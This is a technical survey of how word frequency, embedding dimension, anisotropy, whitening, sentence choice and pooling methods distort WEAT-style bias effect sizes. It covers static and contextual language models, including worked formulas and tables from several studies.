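Two systems can score differently on the same word lists even if their texts describe the groups in the same way, because word frequency, training settings and the distribution of a model's vectors in space can also affect the score. Some of these influences cancel out in d, which subtracts one target set from the other and divides by the spread, but others remain and can be large. When Ono and colleagues evened out the geometry of seven models, 30 of 70 scores changed by more than 0.5.

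### Attribute words that differ in frequency

Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that a neutral word can appear biased just because one attribute word is more common than the other. Their proof covers tests with one attribute word per side and vectors from skip-gram, a word2vec method that learns vectors by predicting the words around each word.

They call a target word w neutral if its co-occurrence statistic is the same with a as with b. In skip-gram, the inner product of two vectors reflects this statistic, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. If the vectors reproduce the statistics perfectly, a neutral word has the same inner product, c, with both attribute words. Cosine similarity divides each inner product by the lengths of the two vectors, so the association score is

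$$s(w) = \frac{c}{\lVert w\rVert}\left(\frac{1}{\lVert a\rVert}-\frac{1}{\lVert b\rVert}\right)$$

If a neutral word w has the same nonzero dot product c with a and b, its score is zero only when the vectors of a and b are equally long. Earlier work found that the squared length of a word vector is a linear function of the logarithm of the word's frequency, so equal lengths require equal frequencies. Suppose c is 2 and the vectors have lengths of 4 for w, 5 for a and 4 for b. The cosine of w is then 0.1 with a and 0.125 with b. This difference of 0.025 is as large as the raw difference behind the 2017 score of 1.06 for mathematics and the arts.

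The effect on WEAT d is less direct. The factor in brackets is the same for every target word, so it produces no difference between X and Y if the two sets have the same average value of $c/\lVert w\rVert$. If the averages differ, d is not zero, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bracket's size but keeps its sign. In a test of only neutral words, a tiny frequency gap between the attribute words would therefore give the same d as a huge one. In real vectors, genuine associations and noise would usually outweigh the effect of a tiny gap.

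Lists of gender words can be unbalanced in frequency. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues, 2023) reports that *he* occurs 11.8 million times in the English Wikipedia and *she* 3.5 million times. The eight male terms on the paper's list occur about three times as often in total as the eight female terms. Ethayarajh and colleagues think the frequency problem often goes unnoticed for gender, because pairs such as *man* and *woman* are about equally common. They expect less balance between pleasant and unpleasant words.

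### Gender scores in shuffled text

Valentini and colleagues used these terms to calculate a gender score for every word in a model's vocabulary. In pretrained GloVe vectors, the 3,000 or so most frequent words leaned male on average, and rarer words leaned female. In word2vec, the male lean was clearest among the 100 most frequent words.

To test whether frequent words lean male because they really appear in more male contexts, the researchers made five copies of Wikipedia with all the words in random order and trained new vectors on each. Shuffling keeps every word's frequency but destroys its context, so no real gender associations remain. The average male lean still grew with frequency in both methods. For words that occurred more than about 10,000 times, the lean was large compared with the variation among words of similar frequency.

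In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022), Valentini, Sosa and colleagues deleted random sentences containing the attribute word *he* from Wikipedia. This cut the count of *he* from about 12 million to 10,000 and hardly changed the count of *she*. They then scored 4,384 words by their similarity to *she* minus their similarity to *he*.

The result depended on the training method. In fastText, which builds word vectors partly from fragments of words, every word leaned female. Any part of this shift that was the same for all words would cancel out in d. In GloVe, frequent words moved towards *she* and rare words towards *he*, so *war* and *battle* could look more female than *hostess*. This shift would change d whenever the words in one target set are more frequent than those in the other.

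The pattern was similar for *african* and *european* and for *rich* and *poor*. In shuffled text, similarity depended on frequency under all 78 combinations of training settings tested. However, the experiment cut a word's frequency more than a thousandfold, a much larger change than the frequency differences in most comparisons, so it is weak evidence of how large the distortion usually is. Valentini and colleagues suggest choosing attribute sets with similar average frequencies, but note that balancing every word in longer lists is hard.

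### Name frequency and racial attitudes

Word frequency can also distort comparisons between text collections. Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, ran WEAT on tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained one word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each area. The test compared European-American and African-American names on pleasantness, and a higher score meant a more negative association for African-American names.

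The table shows how strongly the scores were related to five measures of racial attitudes and segregation. The standard controls include poverty, education, population and region.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Controlling for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias (IAT) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
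| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All the relationships in the first two columns are statistically significant, although three have the opposite of the expected sign. None is significant after controlling for how often African-American names occur relative to European-American ones.

van Loon and colleagues explain this by a tendency of word vectors to group words of similar frequency. Positive words are more common than negative ones, so rare names end up closer to unpleasant words. African-American names are rarer on Twitter where fewer Black people live, which raises the WEAT score there even if people write about the names in the same way.

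The researchers conclude that the measured bias was entirely an artefact, but the evidence is stronger for implicit bias than for segregation. The coefficient for implicit bias falls from 0.23 to 0.06, which fits their explanation well. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 with either set of controls, so its loss of significance does not show that name frequency explains the relationship. They also used the summed difference in scores instead of d, but d also rises if every African-American name moves towards unpleasant words.

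Rare words also make a score easier to manipulate. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, estimated how much each New York Times article contributed to d for science, the arts and gender. Removing the 0.07% of articles that contributed most reversed the sign of d. Many of the most influential articles were about astronomy or contained *hers*, and *astronomy* and *hers* were the rarest words in their respective lists. Removing random articles made a significant difference in only 2 of 36 trials across two text collections and two tests, so such a reversal is unlikely to happen by accident.

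### Embedding dimension and training method

Researchers choose the number of dimensions in a vector before training. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019) found in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings* that this choice often changed a bias score more than the choice of text collection did. With GloVe vectors, even whether Twitter or Wikipedia had the higher bias score depended on the number of dimensions.

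Mirzaev and colleagues measured Direct Bias rather than WEAT d. Direct Bias is the average absolute cosine between a gender direction and each word in a list of supposedly neutral words, such as job titles. It fell towards zero as the number of dimensions increased, which they attribute to a general property of cosine similarity. Two random vectors tend to be closer to a right angle in a space with more dimensions. Their cosine typically has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in n dimensions, or 0.14 for 50 dimensions and 0.06 for 300. Direct Bias shrinks along with the cosines, but d stays the same if all the cosines shrink by the same factor.

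Rai and Awekar (2023), in *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, computed WEAT scores for word2vec and fastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia with seven different numbers of dimensions, from 20 to 1,000. For flowers and insects in word2vec, d averaged 1.12 with a standard deviation of 0.55. For male and female names with career and family, it averaged 1.85 with a standard deviation of 0.04. Part of that stability comes from the upper limit of 2 on d, which compresses differences between high scores. Scores of 1.81 and 1.89, one standard deviation either side of the mean, correspond to a Cohen's d of about 4.3 and 5.8.

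More dimensions tended to lower d in six of the eight word2vec tests but in only three of the eight fastText tests. *An Empirical Study on the Fairness of Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (Sesari, Hort and Sarro, 2022) reports that vectors with fewer dimensions lead to higher bias, which fits the word2vec results better than the fastText ones. Rai and Awekar trained only one model of each size, so random differences between training runs may explain some of the variation.

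For names and careers in fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia, Rai and Awekar report an average d of −0.49, while Lauscher and Glavaš, in *Are We Consistently Biased?*, report 1.83. A difference this large probably comes from text preparation, other settings or an error.

Lauscher and Glavaš also compared different training methods on the same text, and the same method on different text collections. CBOW is the word2vec method that predicts a word from the words around it.

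| Test | CBOW, Wikipedia | fastText, Wikipedia | GloVe, Wikipedia | GloVe, web text | GloVe, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| European-American / African-American names | −0.28 | −0.09 | 1.16 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Male / female names | 1.78 | 1.83 | 1.75 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Mathematics / arts | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.16 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Young / old people's names | 0.09 | −0.61 | 1.17 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

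The text changed the score more than the training method did in the two gender tests, but the training method mattered much more in the ethnicity and age tests. A researcher who compared CBOW vectors from one collection with GloVe vectors from another could therefore find a large difference in racial bias even if the two collections contained the same text.

Word frequency may help explain why GloVe differs so much on ethnicity. Valentini and colleagues found that GloVe gives especially low similarity scores to pairs of words that differ greatly in frequency. The African-American names on the list are relatively rare. Lauscher and Glavaš did not test this explanation.

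When a study trains word vectors with different settings on each text collection, a difference in scores may come from the settings, the texts or both. For instruments and weapons, Brunet and colleagues found an effect size (d) of 0.11 in Simple English Wikipedia and 1.32 in the New York Times, but they used 75 dimensions for the first and 200 for the second.

### When higher cosine similarities cancel out

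In many language models, the vectors cluster around a few directions, so even unrelated words have high cosine similarities. Researchers call this anisotropy, and it also occurs in recent models. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reports average similarities above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several Qwen models. Anisotropy can also vary between layers of the same model. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) describes a sharp rise in the second layer of Llama models, followed by a fall.

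A high average similarity does not by itself distort d. To see when it does, scale every vector to length 1 and let g be how far a word's vector extends along one dominant direction. That direction adds the product of two words' g values to their cosine similarity. Its contribution to the raw difference is

$$(\bar{g}_X-\bar{g}_Y)\,(\bar{g}_A-\bar{g}_B)$$

where each bar marks the average over a word set. If all words have the same g, their cosines all rise equally and the contribution is zero. It is also zero if the target sets differ but the attribute sets do not, or the reverse. If both pairs of sets differ by 0.1, the direction adds 0.01 to the raw difference, whatever the words mean.

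The two target sets can differ in word frequency, and so can the two attribute sets. Valentini and colleagues found that the two directions with the most variation in static embeddings closely tracked word frequency. If pleasant words are more common than unpleasant ones, and one set of names is more common than the other, these directions will raise or lower d.

The average similarity between random words is a poor guide to the error in d. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) distinguishes it from isotropy, which means that vectors use all directions evenly. Adding the same vector to every word vector can greatly raise the average cosine without changing how evenly the vectors spread around their centre. Subtracting a model's average similarity from every cosine is a common correction, but it doesn't change d.

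### Whitening

Ono and colleagues tried a stronger correction called ZCA whitening, which makes vectors vary equally in every direction while changing them as little as possible. They first passed up to 100,000 words or sentences from a Wikipedia-based collection through each model. From the resulting vectors they computed the average vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much the vectors vary in each direction. They then transformed the vector x of each test word:

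$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Subtracting $\mu$ removes what all the vectors have in common. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ divides each main direction by its standard deviation, so a direction with a variance of 100 shrinks tenfold and one with a variance of 0.01 grows tenfold. Before rescaling, the researchers added 0.001 to each variance so that directions with almost no variance would not grow enormously. They then ran WEAT on the transformed vectors with the original word lists.

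They applied this to the ten tests from 2017 in seven models: GloVe, word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, and versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained with SimCSE, a method that pushes the vectors of different sentences apart. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it.

Ono and colleagues count 29 results that either changed significance or moved by more than 0.5. Their count leaves out six that also moved by more than 0.5 but were not significant before or after, including two GPT-2 gender scores that changed sign. Including these six brings the total to 35, half of all the results.

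The largest change was in GPT-2's score for instruments and weapons, which went from −0.87 to 1.05. The original score had a one-sided p-value of 0.9993, which means that almost every reshuffling of the words gave a larger difference. The untreated vectors therefore placed weapons significantly closer to pleasant words than they placed instruments.

Whitening also changed the models' ranking. On the same test, word2vec originally scored highest, at 1.63, followed by the SimCSE version of RoBERTa at 1.47. After whitening, word2vec was fifth at 1.03 and the SimCSE version of RoBERTa was last at 0.15.

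The table compares each model's anisotropy with the effect of whitening. The last two columns give the rank correlations between cosine similarity and people's ratings of word pairs (WordSim-353) and sentence pairs (STS-B), before and after whitening.

| Model | Average cosine before whitening | Tests that changed significance | Average change in d, ignoring sign | Word pairs | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
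| word2vec | 0.059 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.71 → 0.68 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| BERT, SimCSE | 0.386 | 4 | 0.29 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.84 → 0.79 |
| RoBERTa, SimCSE | 0.475 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.85 → 0.81 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 5 | 0.51 | 0.56 → 0.66 | 0.63 → 0.58 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.45 → 0.56 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 5 | 1.05 | 0.26 → 0.62 | 0.43 → 0.60 |

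More anisotropic models did not consistently show larger score changes. GPT-2 was the most anisotropic model and its scores changed most. But RoBERTa is almost as anisotropic, and only one of its ten results changed significance. On average, RoBERTa's scores moved slightly less than those of word2vec, the least anisotropic model.

### Whether whitened scores are more accurate

The case for whitening is strongest for GPT-2. Its original cosines correlated only weakly with human ratings of word pairs, and whitening more than doubled the correlation. The flowers-and-insects test also supports whitening. Almost everyone prefers flowers to insects, so a good measure should find this association in any competent model. Before whitening, d ranged from 0.25 in GPT-2 to 1.54 in word2vec. Afterwards, all seven models scored between 1.10 and 1.32.

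The preference for instruments over weapons is just as widespread, and it appeared in GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa after whitening. Ono and colleagues argue that its absence from the original scores was probably a geometric distortion. By the same reasoning, whitening distorted the SimCSE version of RoBERTa, where the association almost disappeared.

The similarity benchmarks cannot show which scores are right. In that same model, whitening hardly changed the correlation with human similarity ratings of word pairs, but it lowered d by 1.32 for instruments and weapons and by 1.90 for mental and physical disease. Whitening also lowered the correlation for sentence pairs in four of the seven models. There is no independent measure of the vectors' bias against which to check either version of d.

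Whitening enlarges directions with little variance, which may contain mostly noise. Ono and colleagues whitened the vectors using one reference collection and one value for the added constant, and acknowledge that other choices might give different scores. They recommend reporting the whitened scores alongside the original ones.

Eight of the twelve results that lost significance came from the tests on European-American and African-American names. In GloVe, for example, d on the longest name lists fell from 0.95 to 0.24. Ono and colleagues could not identify the reason, but word frequency is a plausible one, at least for static embeddings. Whitening shrinks the directions with the most variation, which track frequency. If whitening removed a frequency effect, the lower scores are more accurate. But it could also have weakened a real association that lay along the same directions. Testing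 whether a name's frequency still predicts its association score after whitening would help distinguish these explanations.

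## Effect sizes for language models, where a word has many vectors

WEAT d requires one vector per word, but a contextual language model produces a new vector each time a word appears. *Bank* gets one vector next to *river* and another next to *loan*. Before computing d, a researcher has to choose the sentences, the layer of the model, a rule for words that the model splits into pieces, and whether to average each word's vectors across sentences. These choices can change d by more than it differs between models and can reverse the models' ranking. One popular method averages d over thousands of sentence combinations, but its p-values don't account for the reuse of the same few words in every combination.

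### Sentences, layers and word pieces

The simplest option is to give the model each word alone. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) does this with BERT, adding only the start and end markers. Other studies put the words into short template sentences or collect real sentences that contain them. Ono and colleagues sampled up to 20 sentences per word from Wikipedia.

A model also computes a vector for each word at every layer. *Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* computes a separate d at each hidden layer and reports the average. Ono and colleagues use only the last layer. *Global Voices, Local Biases* averages the vectors from all hidden layers and computes d once. Its scores for Chinese and Japanese were clearly positive with hidden layers but mixed or negative with BERT's input layer, which ignores context.

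That study compared ten ways of extracting vectors and favoured those with the most varied cosine distances within each word list. But high variation does not show that a method measures associations well, and d falls as the target words' scores vary more.

Models often split rare words into pieces, each with its own vector. In *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested which vector best captures how pleasant a word is. For Llama 3, the correlation with human ratings was 0.41 using the first piece, 0.79 using the average and 0.86 using the last. This makes sense because Llama 3 processes text from left to right, so the first piece's vector contains no information about later pieces.

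*Mind Your Bias* (2022), which re-ran several contextual versions of the test, concludes that the choice of word piece has no apparent effect. That holds for BERT on names and careers, where the scores were between 0.35 and 0.37. But for flowers and insects in OPT, a left-to-right model from Meta, the magnitude of d was 0.24 with the first piece and 0.92 with the last.

### Averaging before or after computing d

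With several sentences per word, a researcher can average the vectors and compute d once, or compute d many times with one sentence per word and average the results. The second method usually gives lower scores, because differences between sentences add to the spread in the denominator. Roughly,

$$d \approx \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{\sigma_w^2 + \Delta^2/4 + \sigma_c^2/k}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the raw difference, $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between words within a set, $\sigma_c$ the standard deviation of a word's score between sentences, and $k$ the number of sentences averaged before computing $d$. If $\Delta$ is 0.10, $\sigma_w$ is 0.05 and $\sigma_c$ is 0.10, $d$ is about 0.82 with one sentence per word and 1.35 with 20 sentences per word.

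Two studies of GPT-2 reported very different effect sizes for European-American and African-American names. Ono and colleagues averaged the vectors before computing d and found 1.24. Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, averaged many values of d and found −0.19. Both studies used the last layer of GPT-2 small, but they used different text and treated word pieces differently, so the order of averaging is only one possible reason for the gap.

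*Mind Your Bias* changed only the sentences. The table shows its scores for male and female names with career and family, ignoring sign.

| Model | Template sentences | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.68 | 1.43 |
| BERT | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| OPT | 0.84 | 0.26 |

OPT has the largest score with templates and the second smallest with Reddit comments. Using a vector for the whole comment instead of one for the name or attribute word lowered ELMo's score from 1.43 to 0.51.

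### The Sentence Encoder Association Test

May and colleagues adapted WEAT to models that represent whole sentences. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts each word into several templates that add little meaning, such as "This is Katie." and "Katie is here." The model turns each sentence into one vector, and SEAT applies the WEAT formula to these vectors in place of word vectors.

Putting each name into several sentence templates increases the number of items without adding any names. With eight names per set and five templates, the permutation test shuffles 80 sentences instead of 16 names. If the 80 items were independent, d would exceed 0.44 by chance only 5% of the time, whereas with 16 items that threshold is 0.99. But five sentences about Katie are not independent evidence about female names. If each name's five sentences have nearly the same score, the appropriate threshold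 is still close to 0.99.

This may help to explain why May and colleagues found that sentence tests tend to give more significant results than word tests but smaller effect sizes. In one test, they compared male and female names on words for competence, using averaged GloVe vectors. The effect size was 1.62 for the words alone and 0.79 for the template sentences, but only the sentence result remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

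They also doubted that SEAT scores measured coherent concepts. The test of mathematics against the arts and the test of science against the arts should give similar results, since both compare technical subjects with artistic ones and use lists of the same size. But in BERT the p-values were 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science, and in GPT they were 0.89 and 0.0001.

Scores also varied with sentence wording. On the competence test, BERT scored −0.81 for words alone, 0.39 in neutral templates and 1.17 when the names appeared in sentences about being an engineer. None of these scores was significant after the correction, so some of the variation may be noise.

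Another of their doubts now has much less support, because the code they used contained an error. In ELMo, the three tests on European-American and African-American names gave lower p-values as the word lists got shorter, although longer lists should make an association easier to detect. *Mind Your Bias* later found that the code had passed each sentence to ELMo as a string of characters, so the model treated every letter as a word. With the error fixed, ELMo's score rose from 0.42 to 1.18 for flowers and insects, and from −0.38 to 1.38 for names and careers. A study that reused the code had the same error.

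The results for BERT and GPT do not depend on this error. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity may not suit these models. They warn against treating the average significant effect size as "an absolute measure of bias", as *RobustDebias* does.

Their comparison between models has a further weakness, because they built the sentence vectors differently for each model. They averaged the word vectors for ELMo, took the last word's vector for GPT and used the vector of a special opening marker for BERT. A difference in d between models could therefore come from how they built the sentence vectors.

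Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, kept the templates but used the inserted word's vector instead of the whole sentence's. This is closer to the original WEAT, though the result still depends on the templates.

### The Contextualized Embedding Association Test

Guo and Caliskan replaced templates with real sentences in their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT). They wanted to measure how an association varies across ordinary contexts. The test has four steps:

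1. Collect sentences containing each target and attribute word, in their case from 500 million Reddit comments written in 2014.
2. Pick one sentence at random for each word, extract the word's vector from it, and compute d.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times with new combinations of sentences.
4. Combine the 10,000 values of d into a weighted average.

The last step uses a random-effects model, a method for combining studies whose true effects may differ. Each draw counts as a study:

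$$d_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i v_i d_i}{\sum_i v_i}, \qquad v_i = \frac{1}{V_i + \tau^2}$$

$V_i$ should be the sampling variance of $d_i$, or how much $d_i$ would vary by chance. $\tau^2$ is the estimated variance of the true effects between draws. The standard error of the pooled value is $1/\sqrt{\sum_i v_i}$, and the p-value is computed from the pooled value divided by this standard error.

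In Guo and Caliskan's formula, $V_i$ is the variance of the words' association scores, which is the square of the standard deviation in d's denominator. It is measured in squared units of cosine similarity, whereas d has no units. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.04, $V_i$ is 0.0016. The sampling variance of d for sixteen words with no association is about 0.27, more than 150 times as large.

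The mistake probably has little effect on the pooled score. When $V_i$ is tiny, $\tau^2$ accounts for almost all the variation between draws, so every draw gets nearly the same weight and the pooled score is close to a plain average.

Using the correct sampling variance would create a different problem by giving larger effects more weight, because d cannot exceed 2 and varies less near that limit. For sixteen words, the approximate variance is 0.27 at a d of 0 but 0.05 at 1.5. If $\tau^2$ were zero, the weighted average of one draw at 0 and another at 1.5 would be 1.26, compared with an unweighted average of 0.75. Applying Fisher's transformation to each d before pooling would largely avoid this, because the variance of the transformed value hardly depends on the size of the effect.

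### What the pooled p-value means

Of the 112 results that Guo and Caliskan report, 100 have a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. Even scores very close to zero, such as 0.02 for one test of racial bias in BERT, are significant.

The p-values are so small because the researcher can shrink the standard error by taking more draws. If d has a standard deviation of 0.3 between draws, the standard error is about 0.003 with 10,000 draws, so any average more than 0.006 from zero is significant. With 1,000 draws, five results were no longer significant, although no pooled score changed by more than 0.1. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) uses 10,000 draws because that is the default in the published code.

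The p-value is therefore for the hypothesis that these particular words have an average d of zero across contexts in the chosen text. It does not account for the choice of words, because all 10,000 draws use the same names and the influence of an unusual name does not average out. Correcting $V_i$ would not fix this, because the formula would still treat the draws as separate studies.

The standard error also seems too small to reflect how much results vary with the choice of contexts. Guo and Caliskan ran each test once with random sentences and once with a fixed set of sentences shared by all models. For names and careers in BERT, the two runs gave 0.92 and 0.41. Since d must lie between −2 and 2, its standard deviation between draws cannot exceed 2, so the standard error of a plain average of 10,000 independent draws cannot exceed 0.02. The gap between the two results is therefore at least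 18 times its standard error. Something other than random variation between draws must differ between the runs, though Guo and Caliskan describe the variation between such runs as low.

### Comparing pooled scores across models

Guo and Caliskan rank ELMo as the most biased of their four models, followed by BERT, GPT and GPT-2. They note that bias falls as the vectors become more sensitive to context, and suggest that such vectors carry fewer general stereotypes.

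Two models can also differ in d because their denominators differ. In the example with a $\sigma_c$ of 0.10, d was 0.82 with one sentence per word. A second model with the same raw difference and the same variation between words, but a $\sigma_c$ of 0.20, would have a d of only 0.47. Its words are just as strongly associated on average, but their scores vary more from sentence to sentence. Reporting the raw difference and $\sigma_c$ for each model would show which explanation applies.

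Using the same sentences for every model, as Guo and Caliskan did in their second run, makes the comparison fairer, but the models still differ in how strongly they respond to context and how they split words. Anisotropy, which is extreme in GPT-2, can also affect the scores.

The full set of 10,000 values is more informative than the pooled score, because a pooled score near zero could mean that d is always small or that it is strongly positive in some contexts and strongly negative in others.

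### Images, speech and video

Ono and colleagues note that the versions of the test for images, speech and video also rely on cosine similarity. The items are pictures, recordings or clips instead of words, so researchers must decide which examples represent a group. A photograph shows age, clothing and background along with gender, and any of these could affect its score.

Recent work on the test still often uses Cohen's labels. Guo and Caliskan shade their results to mark them as small, medium or large, and Ono and colleagues repeat Cohen's thresholds. The labels are no better justified for versions of the test that use other media, such as images. If such a version keeps WEAT's denominator, a more uniform set of photographs raises d just as a more uniform list of words does.

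### Tests on large language models in 2026

Researchers have applied the same formula to the internal vectors of recent open models. For their emoji study, Li and colleagues gave each emoji to Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral without a surrounding sentence and used the last layer's vector for the emoji's final token. The models split emojis into tokens differently. Mistral uses five tokens for the dark skin-tone modifier and two for each of the other modifiers, while Gemma and Qwen use one for every tone.

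Their main test probably had one emoji per set, but a second test grouped all emojis of the same skin tone. For each pair of tones, they averaged d over the standard WEAT attribute lists. The largest average was −0.51, in Llama. An average near zero could still result from strong associations in opposite directions, since the lists cover topics as different as pleasantness and careers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested whether asking a model to reconsider its answer reduces bias. Their sentences describe a person by twelve characteristics, such as race, age and religion. They measured how pleasant the vector for the word *person* was in each sentence. For each characteristic, they divided the difference in pleasantness between two groups, such as white and black, by the standard deviation across both groups' sentences.

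This score has the same form as WEAT d, but the items are sentences, and much of the spread in the denominator comes from the other eleven characteristics. Reducing one bias can therefore make another look larger. In Mistral, reconsidering reduced the overall variance by 73% on average, which cuts the standard deviation to about half. A racial difference that shrank by 40% would then raise the score by 16%. The researchers report that reconsidering amplifies some biases, but part of that increase could come from the smaller denominator.

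Bento, Buzelin and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, scored individual social media users with the same single-word formula as Chuthamsatid and colleagues. They trained BERT to learn one vector for each user, then compared that vector with two word lists. They call the score comparable across word lists of different lengths and variability. The score has no units, but a list with more varied words still gives a lower score for the same raw difference, and shorter lists produce larger scores by chance.

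### Models whose vectors are not public

Guo and Caliskan left out GPT-3 because its interface did not provide word vectors. Some companies sell separate embedding models, like those that Chuthamsatid and colleagues compared, but the vectors from these models are not the ones inside the companies' chat models.

One alternative uses the probabilities that a model assigns to words. *Mind Your Bias* tested a method of this kind, which Kurita and colleagues developed for BERT. For the sentence "The ___ is filthy", the method divides the probability of *termite* in the blank by its probability when *filthy* is also hidden. This corrects for how common *termite* is in general. The method then compares the logarithm of the ratio with the same figure for *orchid*.

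The final score is again a difference between averages divided by a standard deviation, but it uses log probabilities instead of cosine similarities, and the standard deviation is calculated over the attribute words instead of the target words. On flowers and insects, with the full word lists, BERT's absolute scores were 0.72 by cosine similarity and 0.04 by probability. The two tests used slightly different versions of BERT, but a gap this large suggests that the scales are not interchangeable. The probability method also failed on some rare words because their probabilities were too small to represent accurately.

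If a company provides only a model's text output, a researcher can ask the model to assign each attribute word to one of two names, such as *John* or *Amy*. Suppose it assigns seven of eight career words to *John*, but only two of eight family words. The difference in proportions is 0.875 − 0.25 = 0.625. This difference can range from −1 to 1 and is not divided by a standard deviation.

The correlation between the two lists and the two names is 0.63, and doubling it converts the result to the scale of d, giving 1.26. But this figure measures how consistently the model chose between two names, whereas a d of 1.26 from vectors measures how far the similarities of two groups of words overlap. If a model always gives its most likely answer, a preference of 51% to 49% on every word would produce a perfect split and the maximum score of 2. Asking each question many times, with the names in varying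 order, would show how strong the preferences are.

When a model refuses to assign most of the words, its score is based only on the few it did assign. Leaving out refusals can make such a model look more biased than one that answers every question. The score also doesn't measure whether a model's answers agree with its internal associations.

Researchers cannot tell which model is more biased by comparing a vector-based d of 1.2 for an open model with a prompt-based score of 0.8 for a closed one. They can compare the models by giving both the same prompts and reporting the difference in proportions along with the refusal rate. They can also compute WEAT d for the open model, but the closed model has no corresponding figure.

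## Whether the scores agree with other bias measures and with model behaviour

If the effect size d ranks systems by bias, retraining a model or changing the formula should leave the ranking roughly the same, and systems with higher scores should behave in a more biased way. In static embeddings, scores for single words change little when researchers repeat the training, and words rank similarly under different formulas. The link between scores and behaviour is much weaker, and the strongest correlations come from an experiment that took its word lists from the behavioural test.

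### Repeating the training

Training starts from random numbers, so the same algorithm produces slightly different vectors from the same text each time. Du and colleagues measured how much this affects gender scores. They trained 192 sets of vectors, using 32 random seeds for each combination of two algorithms (skip-gram and GloVe) and three text sources (Wikipedia articles and posts from the Reddit forums AskScience and AskHistorians).

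They scored each word against 23 gender pairs, such as *father* and *mother*, using three rules. The first is WEAT's association score with a single attribute word on each side. The second, RIPA, uses inner products instead of cosines. The third takes the word's 100 nearest neighbours and subtracts the share that lean female from the share that lean male.

The intraclass correlation, which measures stability, is 1 when every repetition gives the same scores and falls as repetitions disagree. It was above 0.6 for most words and gender pairs, whichever rule was used. Scores for rare words were less stable. In skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia, the correlation was below 0.5 for 0.01% of frequent words and 0.1% of the full vocabulary.

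Du and colleagues also tested whether words for the same concept give consistent results, using six eight-word lists for mathematics, science, the arts, career and family. Their measure, Cronbach's alpha, is high when the gender pairs that make *algebra* look more male also make *geometry* look more male. Most lists reached the usual threshold of 0.7, and so did the set of gender pairs. But alpha rises with the number of items. Eight words reach 0.7 with an average correlation of only 0.23 between them, and 23 gender pairs reach it with 0.09. So the result is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' finding that individual gender pairs often disagree.

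The mathematics list was consistent in AskScience, but in AskHistorians its consistency was low and varied widely with the algorithm and scoring rule. Comparing the two forums on this list would therefore mean comparing a coherent concept with a much looser one.

Du and colleagues studied the scores of single words and their averages but did not test WEAT d itself, which also depends on the spread of the scores. Stable word scores make a stable d likely when the lists contain common words. But even a score that is perfectly repeatable in each of two systems can represent different amounts of bias in them.

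### Why the formulas correlate but disagree

The three rules agreed poorly with each other by intraclass correlation, but their scores correlated at 0.92 for cosine and RIPA, 0.90 for cosine and the neighbour rule, and 0.84 for RIPA and the neighbour rule.

Both results can be true because an ordinary correlation ignores differences in scale, while the intraclass correlation counts them as disagreement. For two rules with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and an ordinary correlation of r, the version that Du and colleagues used for this comparison equals

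$$\frac{2r\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$$

If both rules have the same spread, this equals r. If one has five times the spread of the other, a correlation of 0.9 gives a value of 0.35. The neighbour score can easily cover much of the range from −1 to 1, while differences in cosine similarity are usually small. Du and colleagues write that rules should agree in "normalised magnitude", so they may have rescaled the scores first, although their formula doesn't include that step.

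The two statistics may also compare different things. For a single word, the intraclass correlation tests whether the rules give their highest scores to the same gender pairs, out of 23. The ordinary correlations seem to be calculated across words. Two rules can both score *nurse* as further female than *engineer* but differ on which gender pair shows this most clearly. This can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was also low when Du and colleagues compared the rules across words for one gender pair at a time.

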